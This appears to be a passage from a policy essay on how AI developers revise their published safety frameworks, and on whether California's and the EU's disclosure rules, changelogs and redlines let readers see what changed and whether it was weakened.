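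Even the lower figures matter for both views of commitment. A consensualist can't treat readers as having accepted a change they had no reasonable chance of noticing. On Molina's account, Paula can end her obligation to John by telling him, but not by privately changing her mind. A developer that publishes a new text without saying what it dropped falls between these two cases, because anyone could find the change by comparing the documents line by line, but few people will.

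### Reasons and lists

California and the European Union now regulate how developers revise their frameworks. According to Zhu, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues say that a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can therefore be legally bound by its framework and still be free to rewrite it.

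Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Each update must include a changelog stating how and why the framework has changed.

Zhu argues that these duties do not give readers what they need, because a developer can justify a change without listing it. Microsoft's changelog entry gives a reason for changing the schedule but doesn't state the change. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

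The evidence for this proposal is suggestive, but it comes from only eight revisions. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, while the length of their accounts mattered less. On the strict standard, developers left 60 per cent of material changes unidentified in the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67 per cent in the five afterwards. There is no sign yet that the law helped, but eight revisions are too few to show that it made no difference.

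Zhu thinks a redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, would meet the new duty automatically. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the February 2026 rewrite. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose accounts did not identify two of them by the strict standard. But a redline doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones, and for two of the five changes, this one left unclear whether Anthropic had strengthened or weakened the commitment. So Anthropic would have had to add some explanation to meet the duty as Zhu describes it.

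A list would not stop a developer from weakening its framework, and it might come too late for people who need to respond. California's thirty days seem to let a developer publish its new rules after it has started to follow them. Employees and legislators who rely on the framework would benefit more from a notice period before the change. The justification would also still be needed. A list can show that a developer dropped a test, but outsiders also need to know whether it did so because the test was useless or because a model was about to fail it.
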